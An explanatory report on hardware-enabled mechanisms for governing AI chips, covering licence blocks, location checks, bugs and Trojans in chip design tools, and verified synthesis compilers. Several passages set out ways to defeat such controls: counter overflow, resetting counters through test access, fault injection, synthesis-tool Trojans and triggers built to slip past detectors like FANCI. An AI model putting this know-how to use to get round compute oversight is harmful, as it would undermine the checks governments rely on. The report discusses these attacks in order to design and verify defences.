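# Verifying governance features on AI chips without auditing every chip

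## What must be trusted before a governance feature on a chip can be believed

A governance feature is a function, built into or attached to an AI accelerator, that records, proves or limits how the accelerator is used. Accelerators are the specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run AI systems. Researchers usually call governance features "hardware-enabled mechanisms". Governments are interested in them because hardware is easier to control than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Advanced accelerators are physical objects, and a handful of companies dominate their supply chain.

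The prover is the party that owns the chips and makes a claim about them, for example that it trained no model above some size. The verifier, typically a government or an inspector, must decide whether to believe the claim. A large data center can hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, each with tens of billions of transistors, so the verifier cannot examine every chip and needs other reasons to believe the claim.

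### The proposed features

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four features. It followed a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. To produce a usage record, the chip measures how much computing a training run uses and signs the figure. A cluster limit caps the number of accelerators that can exchange data at high speed, because training the largest models takes many of them working together. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. The delay gives an estimate of the chip's distance from the server, and measurements from other servers narrow its location to a region. An operating licence is a signed file that permits a set amount of computing, after which the chip stops or slows until its owner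 obtains another licence.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made an early policy case for licences. It proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip, which would block the chip unless its firmware and, where the rules require one, its licence were up to date. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions already present on a processor. Licensing is further off for AI accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and classed on-chip metering, which a licence depends on, as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

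The Chip Security Act, a less ambitious American bill, concerns the location of exported chips. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, though the defence bill had yet to pass. The version Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), counts signal-based location checks, on-site audits and a company's periodic confirmations as "chip security mechanisms". It also states that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch.

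### Why a maker's or owner's word is not enough

Current rules rely heavily on what owners report. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and the developer supplies that number. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical way to check such figures. A developer that would benefit from staying under a threshold has a reason to underreport, so its own figure is not enough to establish the size of a training run.

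Chip makers also have interests, and what they say publicly can differ from what they say privately. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the location mandates in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed the account from MIT Technology Review. This is one lawmaker's recollection of conversations with no written record, and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet. Still, a government that relied only on the trade group would have received a different account of what the hardware can do.

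Nvidia now requires companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show auditors where processors are. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia will add physical inspections after delivery. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, described the software at its launch as an open-source agent that the customer installs and manages, and that cannot disable a chip. Open-source code reassures the customer that the software contains no hidden switch. The government's worry is that the customer could falsify the agent's reports, because the customer controls the machine on which it runs. Unless hardware beyond the customer's reach confirms those reports, the government is still relying on the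 customer's word.

### A licence block

A simple licence block illustrates what would have to be true of better hardware. It is a small circuit on the accelerator with a signature checker, an operation counter and a switch that sets the accelerator to full or reduced speed. The regulator signs each licence with a private key, and only the holder of that key can produce a valid signature. The block stores the matching public key, which lets it check signatures but not produce them, and rejects any licence that fails the check.

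In words, the required property is this: whenever the accelerator runs at full speed, the block holds a validly signed licence, and the number of operations performed under that licence is below the licence's limit. As a formula:

$$\forall t:\quad F(t)\;\Rightarrow\;V(L_t)\;\wedge\;c(t)<\ell(L_t)$$

Here *t* runs over the ticks of the chip's clock, and *F(t)* is true when the accelerator runs at full speed. *L<sub>t</sub>* is the licence in force, *V* is true when the licence's signature is valid, *c(t)* is the number of operations performed under the licence, and *ℓ* is the licence's limit.

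The closest published design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), counts down instead of up. Each block has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls. Petrie would put thousands of copies of the block on each chip. Each copy needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the copies without breaking the ordinary circuits around them.

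An accelerator that never reached full speed would satisfy the formula, so the owner also needs a guarantee that a valid licence unlocks the chip. The formula also allows the same licence to be loaded twice, restarting the count each time. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that prevents this reuse with serial numbers. Each licence contains an identifier for one chip and a licence number, and the chip accepts only a number larger than any it has used before. In Petrie's 2025 design, the block instead generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and accepts only a licence signed for that number. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10<sup>-25</sup>, provided that the random number generator works.

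### From the rule to the working chip

Between a regulator's rule and a chip in a rack lie about nine steps, and the property can fail at any of them.

Engineers first turn the rule into a written specification, a precise list of what the circuit must do. Choosing what to count already carries a risk, because a meter specified to count only floating-point operations misses work done in integer arithmetic. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, which every accelerator already tracks. Its sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or about eleven and a half days at a billion cycles per second.

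A subtler error can come from the definition of "count". Suppose the counter is a 64-bit register, which can hold values up to about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. An accelerator that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second uses up a licence for 10<sup>19</sup> operations in just under three hours, and the block cuts it to a tenth of its speed. The counter keeps running, and about 23 hours later the register overflows and returns to zero. The count is then below the limit again, so the accelerator goes back to full speed even though its licence is used up. The same circuit satisfies the formula at every tick if the specification defines *c(t)* as the contents of the register, but violates it if *c(t)* means operations actually performed.

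The specification then becomes a design. Engineers may write the block as a program in a language such as C and have a tool translate it into hardware (high-level synthesis), or they may write it directly at the register-transfer level (RTL). An RTL description presents a circuit as registers, which hold bits from one clock tick to the next, and the logic that computes their next contents. Engineers usually write it in the languages Verilog or VHDL. The heart of the licence block is a single line of Verilog:

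`assign full_speed = licence_valid && (count < limit);`

Mistakes at this level are often small. The programmer may assume that a number has more bits than the hardware provides, or the signal for a valid licence may be true at power-on, before any check has run.

A synthesis tool converts the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. The tool can make translation errors, but it can also remove a protection while working as intended. Petrie recommends putting several redundant counters inside each block so that an attacker cannot defeat the feature with a single circuit edit. Synthesis tools save area by merging registers that always hold the same value, so they remove the spare counters unless the engineer forbids it. The resulting netlist still computes what the RTL computes, but it no longer has the protection against a single edit.

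Other tools then place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, the geometric drawing from which the factory makes the chip. A badly routed signal can arrive too late, so the switch acts on an outdated value. The layout also determines how much of the accelerator the block controls. A data path that bypasses every block would let the owner compute without a licence, so Petrie calls for an audit of the physical layout.

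A mask shop uses the layout to make masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer onto silicon. A wrong or altered file changes every chip made from those masks. The factory can then introduce more defects. It also needs test access, a way to read and set registers in the finished chip. If nobody closes that access before the chip ships, the owner can reset the counter to zero.

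The firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts, must be trusted next. The 2024 design puts the whole licence check there so that an update could reach chips already sold. The check's safety depends on secure boot, which checks that the maker has signed the firmware, and on rollback protection, which stops a chip from loading an old version. One flawed release can defeat both. Petrie notes that a chip last updated before that release can keep accepting it indefinitely, because its signature is genuine. A thief with the maker's signing key, or a corrupt employee, could also make hostile firmware look legitimate.

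Most governance features also need a secret key in the chip. The root of trust is the part of the chip that holds this key and starts the chain of checks on everything loaded later. The chip can use the key to sign an attestation, a report of its identity and the code it has loaded. Whoever installs the key might keep a copy, and the chip's owner might extract it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that moving the key to a second device in another country would defeat a location check. The 2025 licence design avoids this danger by storing only the regulator's public key in the chip, fixed in the circuit itself. The regulator holds the secret key instead, and anyone who steals it can issue unlimited licences. To address this, Petrie proposes splitting the signing power among several parties.

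The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and tools that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the licence block, it includes the signature checker, the counter, the switch, the design tools, the factory and the regulator's key storage. It does not have to include the whole chip. Petrie's design leaves out the circuitry that carries licences to the blocks, because an attacker who controls that circuitry can stop the chip by withholding a licence but cannot forge one.

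### Three questions that need separate answers

To believe a governance feature on a chip, one must trust that the specification is right, that the tools preserved it, and that the chip matches the engineers' design. Evidence for one of these does little to support the others, and much confusion about "verified" hardware comes from conflating them.

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, to show that a design satisfies a written specification. It can cover every possible input, which no test can. But if the specification defined the count as the contents of the register, a licence block with the overflowing counter would still pass. People have to catch that error by checking the specification against the rule and trying to break it. Petrie wants reviewers with no ties to chip makers, because chip makers also want to keep costs low and limit disruption to customers.

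A proof about the RTL also does not cover changes that later tools make to the design, as the merged counters show. Even if the layout is correct, the verifier still has to confirm that the chip in the rack matches it and, because a key may have been stolen, that a signed report came from the chip that supposedly sent it. O'Gara and colleagues think exhaustive proof for every component under all relevant conditions is probably out of reach, and would focus on the most security-critical components. That seems sensible for the design, but such proofs cannot show that the factory built the chip as designed.

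### Mistakes, saboteurs and owners

How strong the evidence must be depends on who might have caused the fault. Ruling out honest mistakes takes the least evidence, because nobody chose where to put them and ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding them. A mistake in the design also appears in every chip of that type.

A dishonest designer, toolmaker or factory can choose a fault that tests will miss. One such fault is a hardware Trojan, a deliberate, hidden change to a circuit. A Trojan in the licence block might force full speed whenever a particular 128-bit number arrives in the licence field. A tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need on the order of 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. Sabotage can also harm the owner by giving someone a hidden way to shut down chips or leak data from them, so both the prover and the verifier need assurance. Petrie lists protection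 from such abuse among the design's goals. Rival states would need still more assurance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate guard processor sealed in with the accelerator (flexHEG). In it, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues argue that the design would have to be open to audit and the supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction.

O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly protected a user's secrets from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker. A dishonest owner also has physical access to the chip, and CNAS warned that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-funded attacker with such access. Such an attacker can disturb the voltage at the right instant to make the circuit skip a check, or cut and rejoin wires with a focused ion beam. The threat model for the 2025 licence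 design is a clandestine project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. The design's main defence is that each chip would need thousands of delicate edits. This argument is plausible, but it rests on paper analysis rather than an attempt to break a working chip, and the necessary microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper.

The protection a chip needs depends largely on whether its owner fears being caught tampering with it. CNAS distinguishes settings in which attackers spend little and fear discovery, spend heavily but in secret, or attack openly. Tamper-evident hardware, on which an attack leaves marks that an inspector can quickly find, may be enough against a secretive owner if inspections happen, but it does little against one who no longer cares about being caught. Checking chips as they leave the factory is not enough either, because a chip that matched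 its layout on delivery may have been altered a month later. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department require reports of evidence of tampering or spoofing, but this requirement helps only if tampering leaves evidence and somebody looks for it.

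## Tests of chip design tools, and what a dishonest tool could do

Software does most of the conversion from the engineers' description of a licence block to the layout that goes to the factory. Even a block this small has thousands of gates in its netlist, so engineers rarely read the netlist and rely on the tools to produce it correctly. Researchers have measured the tools' error rates by running them on random designs.

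### How random testing works

The method, known as fuzzing, comes from testing ordinary compilers. A generator writes thousands of valid programs that combine the language's features in ways few people would. Testers compile each program with an ordinary compiler and run it, then use the high-level synthesis tool to turn the same program into a hardware design, which they run in a simulator. If the results differ, one of the translations is wrong. The testers then delete as much of the program as they can while the results still differ, until they have a few lines to send to the toolmaker.

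Herklotz, Du and colleagues at Imperial College London tested four tools on 6,700 random C programs for their 2021 paper, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of High-Level Synthesis Tools*. The programs used only parts of C that all four tools support, leaving out pointers and floating-point numbers. The team also added random optimisation instructions, such as unrolling a loop. Each program ended by combining its variables into a single number, so that an error anywhere was likely to change the result. The team found 1,191 programs on which at least one tool failed. They did not have time to trace every failure, but found at least eight separate bugs.

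One of the bugs was in Vivado HLS, a commercial tool from Xilinx. The test program shifts a number two places to the right, one place at a time. The correct answer is 73,741,823, but the generated hardware returned 6,632,959 because it had lost a single bit. Another bug, in the open-source tool Bambu, appeared only if the program also increased an unrelated variable by one.

Herklotz and Wickerson (2020), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, had already tested logic synthesis, the step from RTL to netlist. They generated random Verilog designs and compared each one with its netlist using an equivalence checker, a program that tries to prove that two circuits always behave alike. The most recent of these campaigns tested placement and routing. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026), in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, generated random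 netlists and compared each one with the version produced by Vivado, the main design tool of Xilinx, now owned by AMD.

| Step | Tool | Random designs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to RTL (Herklotz and colleagues) | Bambu 0.9.7 | 6,700 | 918 (13.7%) |
| | LegUp 4.0 | 6,700 | 167 (2.5%) |
| | Vivado HLS 2019.1 | 6,700 | 83 (1.2%) |
| | Intel i++ 18.1 | 6,700 | 26 (0.4%) |
| RTL to netlist (Herklotz and Wickerson) | Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 7,164 (27.1%) |
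| | Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 611 (2.3%) |
| | Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 1,134 (2.4%) |
| | XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 539 (1.1%) |
| | Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0 |
| Placement and routing (Cosgrove and colleagues) | Vivado 2024.2 | 57,316 | 1,904 (3.3%) |

The figures for C to RTL count both crashes and wrong designs, while the others count only wrong netlists. A crash matters much less to a verifier, because a tool that crashes delivers no circuit. *Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis* (Herklotz Grave, 2024), a doctoral thesis by the first author of the C study, describes the 1.2% for Vivado HLS as incorrect designs. That may be nearly right, since both Vivado HLS bugs that the team isolated produced wrong designs, but the original count does not separate wrong designs from crashes.

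All three studies concern tools for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure. Makers of AI accelerators mostly use other tools, whose failure rates could be higher or lower.

### What the failure rates mean

These percentages are not the chance that a particular design will come out wrong. One bug in a common feature can cause hundreds of failures. When Bambu's developers fixed a single bug during the study, the number of failures fell from 918 to 17. Quartus Prime Lite, a sister product of Quartus Prime, failed 17 of 43 tests, all because of one function that converts numbers to signed form. It failed none of 137 once the testers stopped using that function. The test designs were also harder than normal ones. Cosgrove and colleagues generated netlists that a synthesis tool would not produce, because they expected Vivado's developers to have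 already tested the usual kind well.

Quartus Prime has the best record in the table, with no failures in 80,300 tests. If the tests were independent, this would put its true failure rate below about one in 27,000 with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to random Verilog of the same kind, so it doesn't cover designs with features that the generator never produces.

Newer versions of a tool are not always safer. Herklotz and colleagues ran 3,645 programs through three releases of Vivado HLS. The oldest release failed on 62 of them and the later two on fewer, but some programs failed in the oldest, passed in the next and failed again in the newest. Certified tools can also have bugs. Vivado has certificates under two international safety standards, and Cosgrove and colleagues still isolated two bugs in its 2024.2 version. AMD confirmed one and fixed it in version 2025.2.

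The number of known bugs also depends on how thorough the tests are. According to *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025), Herklotz and Wickerson's generator took two years and about 16,000 hours of processor time to find 11 bugs. *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) argues that this generator builds its designs from simple material, which limits what it can find, and that the designs of another generator, EvoHDL, vary too little. Bugs that only an unusual design would trigger may therefore remain undiscovered. In a 2025 conference talk, *Testing and verifying the tools of hardware design*, Wickerson called the current tools too buggy for safety-critical or security-critical work. He has a stake in the alternative because he co-developed Vericert, a synthesis tool with a machine-checked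 proof, but the published bugs support his claim.

The outlook for the licence block is better than the table suggests. The block is small and fairly conventional, so an honest tool will probably translate it correctly. The first customer would also notice and report most errors, because a faulty signature checker would usually reject valid licences.

The verifier has to worry about the rare error that makes the block too permissive. If the block accepts a licence it should refuse, or loses a high bit of the operation count, everything appears to work. Honest customers do not send forged licences, so ordinary use will not expose the fault. Signature checking also relies heavily on shifts, single-bit selections and conversions between number sizes, which are among the operations the tools got wrong.

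Someone who knows of an unfixed bug can exploit it too. A designer could write a signature check whose source code is correct and passes review, but which contains code that one version of a tool mistranslates. If anybody noticed, the designer could blame the tool. Such bugs can stay unfixed for years. For example, Herklotz and Wickerson did not report the failures they found in XST, an older Xilinx tool, because nobody was actively maintaining it.

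### When the tool itself is dishonest

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a more troubling possibility in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then restore the clean source code. A compiler built from that source with the altered compiler would still contain both alterations, and nobody could find them by reading the source.

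A synthesis tool does not normally translate itself, so a Trojan in it cannot perpetuate itself in quite this way. But an altered compiler could alter the synthesis tool while building it. More simply, an employee of the toolmaker could edit the tool. A licence block would be an easy target, because its signature algorithm would probably be a public standard and the tool could be programmed to recognise the circuit.

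Pilato, Basu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis* how little such an edit requires. They imagined a rogue employee who hides the change in a regular update for selected customers, and they altered Bambu to insert three kinds of hardware Trojan. One slows the circuit down, another wastes energy, and the third weakens circuits that perform cryptography. The first adds empty steps, in which the circuit does nothing, that stay dormant until a certain time has passed or a particular input arrives. In a small signal-processing filter, one empty step made a run 3% longer and two made it 6% longer, while the circuit grew by less than 1%.

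According to Pilato and colleagues, the usual checks would miss this Trojan. The circuit still gives the right answers, so simulation finds no mismatch. Equivalence checks between the C program and the RTL ignore timing, because the synthesis tool chooses the timing. Engineers have no correct sequence of steps to compare with the one the tool produces, and every later check uses the altered RTL as its reference.

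Their argument is convincing for a Trojan that changes only the timing. A Trojan that makes the licence block accept a forged licence would change the block's output, so a complete equivalence check could expose it. But timing can also matter to a licence block, because its rule must hold at every clock tick. A long run of empty steps between the counter and the switch would leave the accelerator at full speed after its licence had run out.

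Random inputs offer little protection against a deliberate trigger. Cosgrove and colleagues could prove only 3,475 of their netlists equivalent to the originals. They accepted another 49,897 because the outputs matched on 100,000 random inputs each. That was reasonable for accidental bugs, since the prover had found every bug that the simulator confirmed. But 100,000 random inputs would almost certainly miss a 128-bit trigger.

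A saboteur can also attack a design after the RTL is finished. *SynFuzz* (2025) lists attacks through the logic synthesis tool and through the cell library, the catalogue of gates from which the tool builds a netlist. Most existing hardware fuzzers test the RTL, so they cannot find faults introduced later.

### Searching a design for hidden logic

A verifier who suspects the designers or their tools can search the design itself for hidden functions. A hidden function needs a trigger, since testers would otherwise find it by accident. The trigger can be a particular value, a sequence of values or the passage of time. A 40-bit counter that advances a billion times per second reaches its maximum in about 18 minutes, but a simulator running at a thousand ticks per second would take about 35 years to get there.

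One way to find triggers is to look for logic that almost never affects anything. A program called FANCI does this by estimating a "control value" for pairs of wires, which is how often flipping the first wire changes the second when the other inputs are set at random. In a circuit that compares its input with a 128-bit trigger, flipping one bit changes the result only when the other 127 bits match, so the control value is 2<sup>-127</sup>. FANCI lists the wires with unusually low values for a person to examine. In its developers' tests on a public collection of sample Trojans, it flagged at least one wire in every backdoor.

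This method would be difficult to apply to a licence block, because legitimate security logic also consists of comparisons that almost never succeed. When the block checks that a licence carries the block's current 128-bit nonce, the comparison has the same tiny control value as a Trojan's trigger. The method would therefore flag the block's own protections, and a reviewer would have to tell them apart from Trojans. That is feasible for a block of about 40,000 transistors but would be a great deal of work for a whole accelerator.

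An attacker who knows the method can also design around it. Suppose the Trojan checks its trigger four bits at a time over 32 ticks and stores a single bit recording whether every group so far has matched. At each tick, flipping one of the four bits changes the result only if the other three match and the stored bit is on, which is true in one of the sixteen possible settings of those other bits. Ordinary circuits contain many inputs that affect the result this rarely, yet the full trigger is as hard to guess as before.

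The search also covers only the description that the verifier receives. If the synthesis tool adds a Trojan, it won't be in the RTL, so the verifier would have to search the netlist as well. Chip makers treat both as trade secrets, and they often buy parts of their designs from suppliers who deliver them encrypted.

### Can independent tools check each other?

For ordinary compilers, there is a good answer to Thompson's attack. David A. Wheeler set it out in his 2009 dissertation under the name diverse double-compiling. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its source code, and *T* a compiler from an unrelated maker. First *T* compiles the source into a new compiler, *B*<sub>1</sub>. Then *B*<sub>1</sub> compiles the same source again:

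$$B_1=T(s),\qquad B_2=B_1(s)$$

*B*<sub>1</sub> will not match *A* byte for byte, because *T* generates machine code differently. But both *B*<sub>1</sub> and *A* should behave as the source specifies, and two compilers that behave alike produce the same output from the same input. So if the makers of *A* built it by compiling *s* with *A*, *B*<sub>2</sub> should be identical to *A*. A Trojan like Thompson's would make the two differ, unless *T* contained a matching one. The test shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

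Reproducible builds use a simpler comparison. Developers remove accidental variation, such as time stamps, so that the same source and tools always produce the same bytes. Outsiders can then repeat the build and compare the results. If chip tools worked this way, the comparison could expose tampering by the rogue employee in Pilato and colleagues' scenario, because an outsider with a clean copy of the tool would get a different result from the targeted customer's. It would not expose a Trojan that the maker had put in every copy.

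Both methods are hard to apply to commercial chip tools. Diverse double-compiling requires the tool's source code, which vendors keep secret. Cosgrove and colleagues had to test Vivado without seeing how it works. They gave up on testing placement and routing in Altera's Quartus, partly because some of its building blocks are encrypted.

Even with the source, two different chip tools would not necessarily produce identical output. Two honest synthesis tools can turn the same RTL into quite different netlists, and a netlist has no single correct placement. In Cosgrove and colleagues' tests, Vivado changed the structure of all 55,757 netlists it processed successfully. Some placement and routing tools also use random numbers, so the same tool can produce two different layouts from one netlist. Small edits to the source code can also change the output. In Wickerson's example, joining two lines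 changed the name of a wire in the netlist because the name contained a line number.

A toolmaker could remove much of this variation by recording the random seed and the exact version of the software. Several parties could then reproduce a layout, and a match would rule out tampering limited to one company's computers. But they would all be running the same maker's program, so they would also reproduce any Trojan it contained.

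For a small block, the verifier can have two unrelated tools translate the same RTL, then use an equivalence checker to test whether the netlists behave the same, instead of comparing them byte by byte. The C tests suggest that disagreement between tools would expose most accidental errors. In those tests, 1,191 programs failed in at least one of the four tools, and the tools' separate failure counts add up to 1,194, so at most three programs failed in more than one tool.

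A saboteur is harder to guard against, because he can attack both tools, or the checker. The tools may also share components. Herklotz and Wickerson's equivalence check used Yosys to read the designs, so when they tested Yosys itself, the same bug could affect both sides of the comparison and go unnoticed. Comparing behaviour also wouldn't reveal that a tool had removed Petrie's redundant counters.

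Open-source tools would remove some of these obstacles. Several governments could each build Yosys from its published source, using a compiler they had checked by Wheeler's method, and confirm that they all obtained the same netlist for the licence block. Open-source tools are not necessarily more error-prone than commercial ones. In Herklotz and Wickerson's tests, Yosys 0.9 mistranslated about as large a share of its random designs as Vivado did, though the two tools received different designs. The Yosys developers fixed most of the reported bugs within a day. However, an advanced accelerator also needs the factory's confidential cell library and commercial layout software, so the governments would still need some way to check the closed tools' translation of the netlist into a layout.

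## Proofs about design tools: verified compilers and high-level synthesis

Random tests can reveal bugs in a design tool but cannot show that none remain. A verified compiler offers stronger evidence because it comes with a machine-checked proof that covers every program it accepts. A government that distrusts the toolmaker can run the check itself.

The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, which translates C for ordinary processors. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved it correct using Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of the proofs people write in it. Researchers have since used Coq and similar programs to verify hardware design tools.

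### What a compiler theorem guarantees

In a 2021 paper, Herklotz Grave and three colleagues presented Vericert, which extends CompCert so that it turns C into Verilog. Its correctness theorem is:

$$\forall C,V,B:\quad \mathrm{HLS}(C)=\mathrm{OK}(V)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{Safe}(C)\;\Rightarrow\;\bigl(V\Downarrow B\;\Rightarrow\;C\Downarrow B\bigr)$$

Here *C* is the source program, *V* is the Verilog, and *B* is a behaviour, either finishing with a particular result or running forever. *V* ⇓ *B* means that the circuit has that behaviour. The first condition is that the tool produced a circuit. The second is that the program never does anything the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. When both hold, the circuit can do only what the program could do.

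Suppose the program checks a licence and returns 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise. If the program returns 0 for a forged licence, the circuit must return 0 as well. The Vivado HLS bug that lost a bit during a shift would violate this theorem, because the circuit returned a result that the program could not. But if the program accepts forged licences, a correctly translated circuit will accept them too.

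The first condition allows the tool to refuse a program, so a tool that refused every program would satisfy the theorem. But a refusal, like a crash, doesn't harm the verifier. The second condition is riskier, because if the program copies a licence into an array that is too small, the program's behaviour is undefined and the theorem no longer restricts the circuit. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence that the C program has no undefined behaviour.

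### From C to Verilog, step by step

Unmodified CompCert does the first part of the translation, passing the program through a series of intermediate languages with a proof for each step. Vericert takes over at three-address code, in which each instruction does one small operation, such as adding two numbers. By then CompCert has removed unused code and worked out constants in advance, but it has not yet fitted the variables into the few registers of an ordinary processor. A circuit does not need that step because it can have as many registers as the designer likes.

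Vericert next converts the instructions into a state machine written in a new language called HTL. Each instruction becomes a state that specifies what to compute and which state comes next. In the paper's example, an instruction that sets a variable to 3 becomes state 8, which puts 3 in register 5 and moves to state 7.

To prove this step correct, the team defined the program and the state machine as matching when their registers and memory hold the same values and the state number corresponds to the current instruction. The team then proved that if the two match before an instruction, they match again after the machine has taken one or more steps. Memory made this difficult because CompCert numbers every byte and treats memory as infinite, while the circuit's memory is finite and delivers four bytes at a time. Proofs about reading and writing memory took up 1,189 of the 3,069 lines of proof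 for this step.

A third step moves the program's arrays into a separate memory block with its own small control circuit. The last step turns the state machine into Verilog. Each has its own proof that the behaviour stays the same.

All these proofs show that the circuit does whatever the program does. The theorem requires the reverse, that the program does whatever the circuit does, so the team also proved that the Verilog has only one possible behaviour. If the circuit does *B* and the program does *B′*, then by the first proofs the circuit also does *B′*. Since the circuit has only one possible behaviour, *B* and *B′* must be the same.

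Vericert took about a year and a half of one person's work, of which only three months went into writing the tool. The translation is 1,721 lines of Coq, and the theorems and proofs are another 8,355.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof depends on a mathematical definition of what Verilog means, which in Vericert is 431 lines long. If a synthesis tool interprets Verilog differently, the proof is about a different circuit from the one that gets built. For example, real Verilog tools silently widen some numbers to match others in the same expression, which can change the result. The definition omits this widening, so Vericert puts braces around every expression to prevent it. The definition also omits continuous assignments, such as the central `assign` line in the licence block. Vericert does not generate these, but an engineer connecting its output to the rest of the chip would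 probably write some.

The verifier must also trust the definition of C, Coq's proof checker, and the process that extracts a runnable program from Coq. The extracted program is in OCaml, so it needs an OCaml compiler, and Thompson's attack could apply to that compiler. The code that prints the circuit as text is unproved, so the verifier must trust it too.

Herklotz Grave and colleagues found an error in the code Vericert uses to print Verilog, although they described the definitions of C and Verilog as the only parts of the compiler that need trust. They ran Vericert on 155,267 random C programs, and it rejected about three quarters of them, mostly because they used features it does not support. Of the 40,418 it translated, 39 gave wrong results. The printing code had used Verilog's symbol for logical negation, `!`, which turns any nonzero number into 0, instead of the symbol for bitwise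 negation, `~`, which flips each bit. After the team corrected the symbol, all the translated programs passed.

The many tests found no error in the part the proof covers, which is good evidence for the proof. They also show that a saboteur would look at the parts it doesn't cover, which are the printing code and the program that runs the tool. Together these come to 775 lines, few enough for several suspicious governments to read.

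The 2021 version of Vericert would still be a poor fit for the licence block. It can compile a program that takes inputs, but the theorem does not cover such programs. The theorem would apply if an engineer wrote a licence into the program as a constant, but the resulting circuit would check only that licence. Vericert also supports only 32-bit integers and rejects comparisons between unsigned numbers, which a counter would normally use. It does not support global variables, which a C programmer would usually use to keep a count between runs.

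A deeper mismatch concerns timing. The theorem compares only final results, and its proof allows the circuit any finite number of clock cycles per instruction. A tool could therefore add empty steps, as Pilato and colleagues' altered version of Bambu did, and still satisfy the theorem.

### The cost in speed

On 27 numerical programs, Vericert's circuits took about 27 times as long to run as those from LegUp, an unverified tool, and were about 10% larger. The paper's abstract gives the slowdown more loosely, as about an order of magnitude. Most of the slowdown came from division. Vericert's circuits do each division in a single clock cycle, which forces the whole circuit to use a slow clock, on average 13 MHz against LegUp's 111 MHz. When division was replaced with a loop of simpler operations, Vericert's circuits took only about twice as long as LegUp's.

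That remaining gap came from optimisations Vericert lacked, not from the proof. With two groups of optimisations turned off, LegUp's circuits ran no faster than Vericert's. The main missing optimisation was scheduling, which lets independent instructions run in the same clock tick.

In his 2024 thesis, Herklotz Grave added scheduling for stretches of code without loops. A checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness examines each schedule and rejects any that could change the program's behaviour, so he did not need to prove the scheduler itself correct. Even a complicated or deliberately sabotaged scheduler therefore cannot make the circuit compute a wrong result.

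An early version of Vericert was up to 8 times slower than Bambu. With scheduling, Vericert was 1.6 times slower than Bambu without optimisations and 3.6 times slower than Bambu with them. These figures are not comparable with the 2021 figures, which compared Vericert with LegUp.

A slowdown of this size would matter for an accelerator's arithmetic units but hardly at all for checking a signature, which happens once per licence. The operation counter must keep up with the accelerator, but it is simple enough for an engineer to write at the register-transfer level.

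### Proofs that start closer to the hardware

A language that describes what happens at each tick suits the licence rule better than C. Bluespec is one such language. Its designs consist of actions with conditions attached, and each action takes effect completely or not at all. Braibant and Chlipala (2013), in *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis*, built a verified compiler for a simplified version called Fe-Si. Their theorem is:

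$$\forall \Gamma:\quad \mathrm{Next}_{\text{Fe-Si}}(\Gamma,A)=\mathrm{Next}_{\text{RTL}}(\Gamma,\mathrm{compile}(A))$$

Here *A* is the design, and Γ is the contents of its inputs, registers and memories at one tick. "Next" gives the outputs and the new contents at the following tick. So if the source and the RTL start with the same contents and receive the same inputs, they agree at every later tick. An engineer who proved the licence rule for the Fe-Si source would know that it also holds for the RTL.

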